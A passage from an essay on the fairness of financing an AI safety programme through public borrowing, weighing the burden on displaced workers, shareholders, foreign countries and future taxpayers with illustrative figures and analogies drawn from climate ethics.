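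An equal tax of $435 each would take more than 0.7% of the programmer's yearly income and about 0.1% of the shareholder's. The programmer has gained nothing from the boom and did little to cause the danger. If the shareholder paid the whole $870, it would take only about 0.2% of the shareholder's income. To shift the bill to shareholders, a government would have to tax capital more effectively than the US does now.

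Countries without frontier labs have the strongest complaint. An AI catastrophe could kill their people too, but they can't vote for the governments that regulate the labs. Gardiner notes that charging future generations for climate policy resembles asking vulnerable countries such as Bangladesh and Haiti to pay richer ones to stop emitting. According to Bernstein, the legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach think a climate treaty might involve some payments from poor countries to rich ones, and would accept this if the treaty couldn't work without it.

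Rendall suggests that countries with relatively little public debt, such as the Nordic countries and South Korea, should borrow for clean technology research. If Norway borrowed for AI safety, it would be paying to reduce a danger that comes mostly from American and Chinese companies. That could be generous and sensible, but Norway would be helping because it could afford to, and the countries that host the labs would still owe more.

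### Do you owe anything for being spared?

Suppose a company builds a fireworks factory next to your house and then installs sprinklers. The sprinklers make you safer, but you don't owe the company anything for them. The company created the danger, so it should pay to reduce it.

Now suppose the company can't afford sprinklers and another neighbour buys them. The neighbour should first try to get the money back from the company. If that fails, it seems fair for everyone living nearby to contribute, since otherwise one innocent person would pay for everybody's protection. You might owe more if you had bought shares in the factory.

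A later taxpayer who avoids an AI catastrophe is in a similar position. They owe nothing to the developers who created the risk. They may owe something to the other taxpayers who paid for protection, but those taxpayers also voted for the politicians who let the company build the factory. The table uses illustrative figures to show why the taxpayer's point of comparison matters.

| | Displaced worker's income | Shareholder's income | Each person's risk of death from AI |
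|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous AI | $60,000 | $100,000 | 0% |
| Dangerous AI without the safety programme | $40,000 | $300,000 | 2% |
| Dangerous AI with the safety programme | $40,000 | $300,000 | 1% |

Compared with having dangerous AI and no safety programme, the programme is worth $100,000 each to the worker and the shareholder, far more than a $435 tax. But compared with a world without dangerous AI, the worker has lost $20,000 a year and faces a risk of death that would be worth $100,000 to remove. The tax adds slightly to the worker's losses. The shareholder faces the risk too, but gains $200,000 a year.

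If the government could have prevented the danger, the first row seems the right comparison. The worker then owes nothing for being spared, while the shareholder owes something because of the extra income. If foreign labs would have built the same AI anyway, the situation in the first row was never possible, and protection is more like national defence, which people normally help pay for according to their means even though they did nothing to provoke the enemy.

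Developers can owe money for the danger they created, even if the catastrophe never happens and nobody is harmed. Similarly, most countries would punish a drunk driver for endangering other people, even if the driver got home without hitting anybody.

### Consent and old debts

Later generations can't agree to a loan before they exist. Even if they could, Gardiner thinks their consent would count for little, because they would be choosing under the threat of a catastrophe. But most of the people who will repay a ten-year AI loan can vote today. The main exceptions are immigrants who haven't arrived yet and children, since an eight-year-old will be eighteen when the loan falls due.

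A vote in favour of the loan means less if people don't understand what it will cost them, and American households seem to ignore most of their future taxes. A government could partly address this by publishing the expected repayment per household and deciding in advance which taxes will pay for it.

Another advantage of deciding early is that most voters don't yet know whether they will get rich from AI or lose their job to it, so a rule that the winners will repay the loan would work like insurance. Many people who would vote against such a rule after becoming rich might support it now.

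Later Americans will also inherit other federal debt, which already comes to roughly $89,000 per American. An extra $435 seems trivial beside that, but a government could say the same about dozens of other loans. Each might look fair by itself even if the total was far too high. Gardiner worries that a climate bank would lead to demands for similar banks for disarmament, biodiversity and much else.

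Inheriting debts from earlier governments doesn't entitle today's taxpayers to leave larger ones to their children. In Corvino's tennis club, if the first pair leaves the court messy, the second pair can complain but must still tidy up for the third.

A safety loan is easier to defend than much of the existing debt if it lowers the risk for the people who repay it. If the government wastes the money, those people have a reasonable complaint, but refusing to repay would mostly hurt bondholders who lent in good faith. Because the loan lasts only ten years, the government can tax many of the voters who approved it, unless it keeps refinancing the loan until they die.
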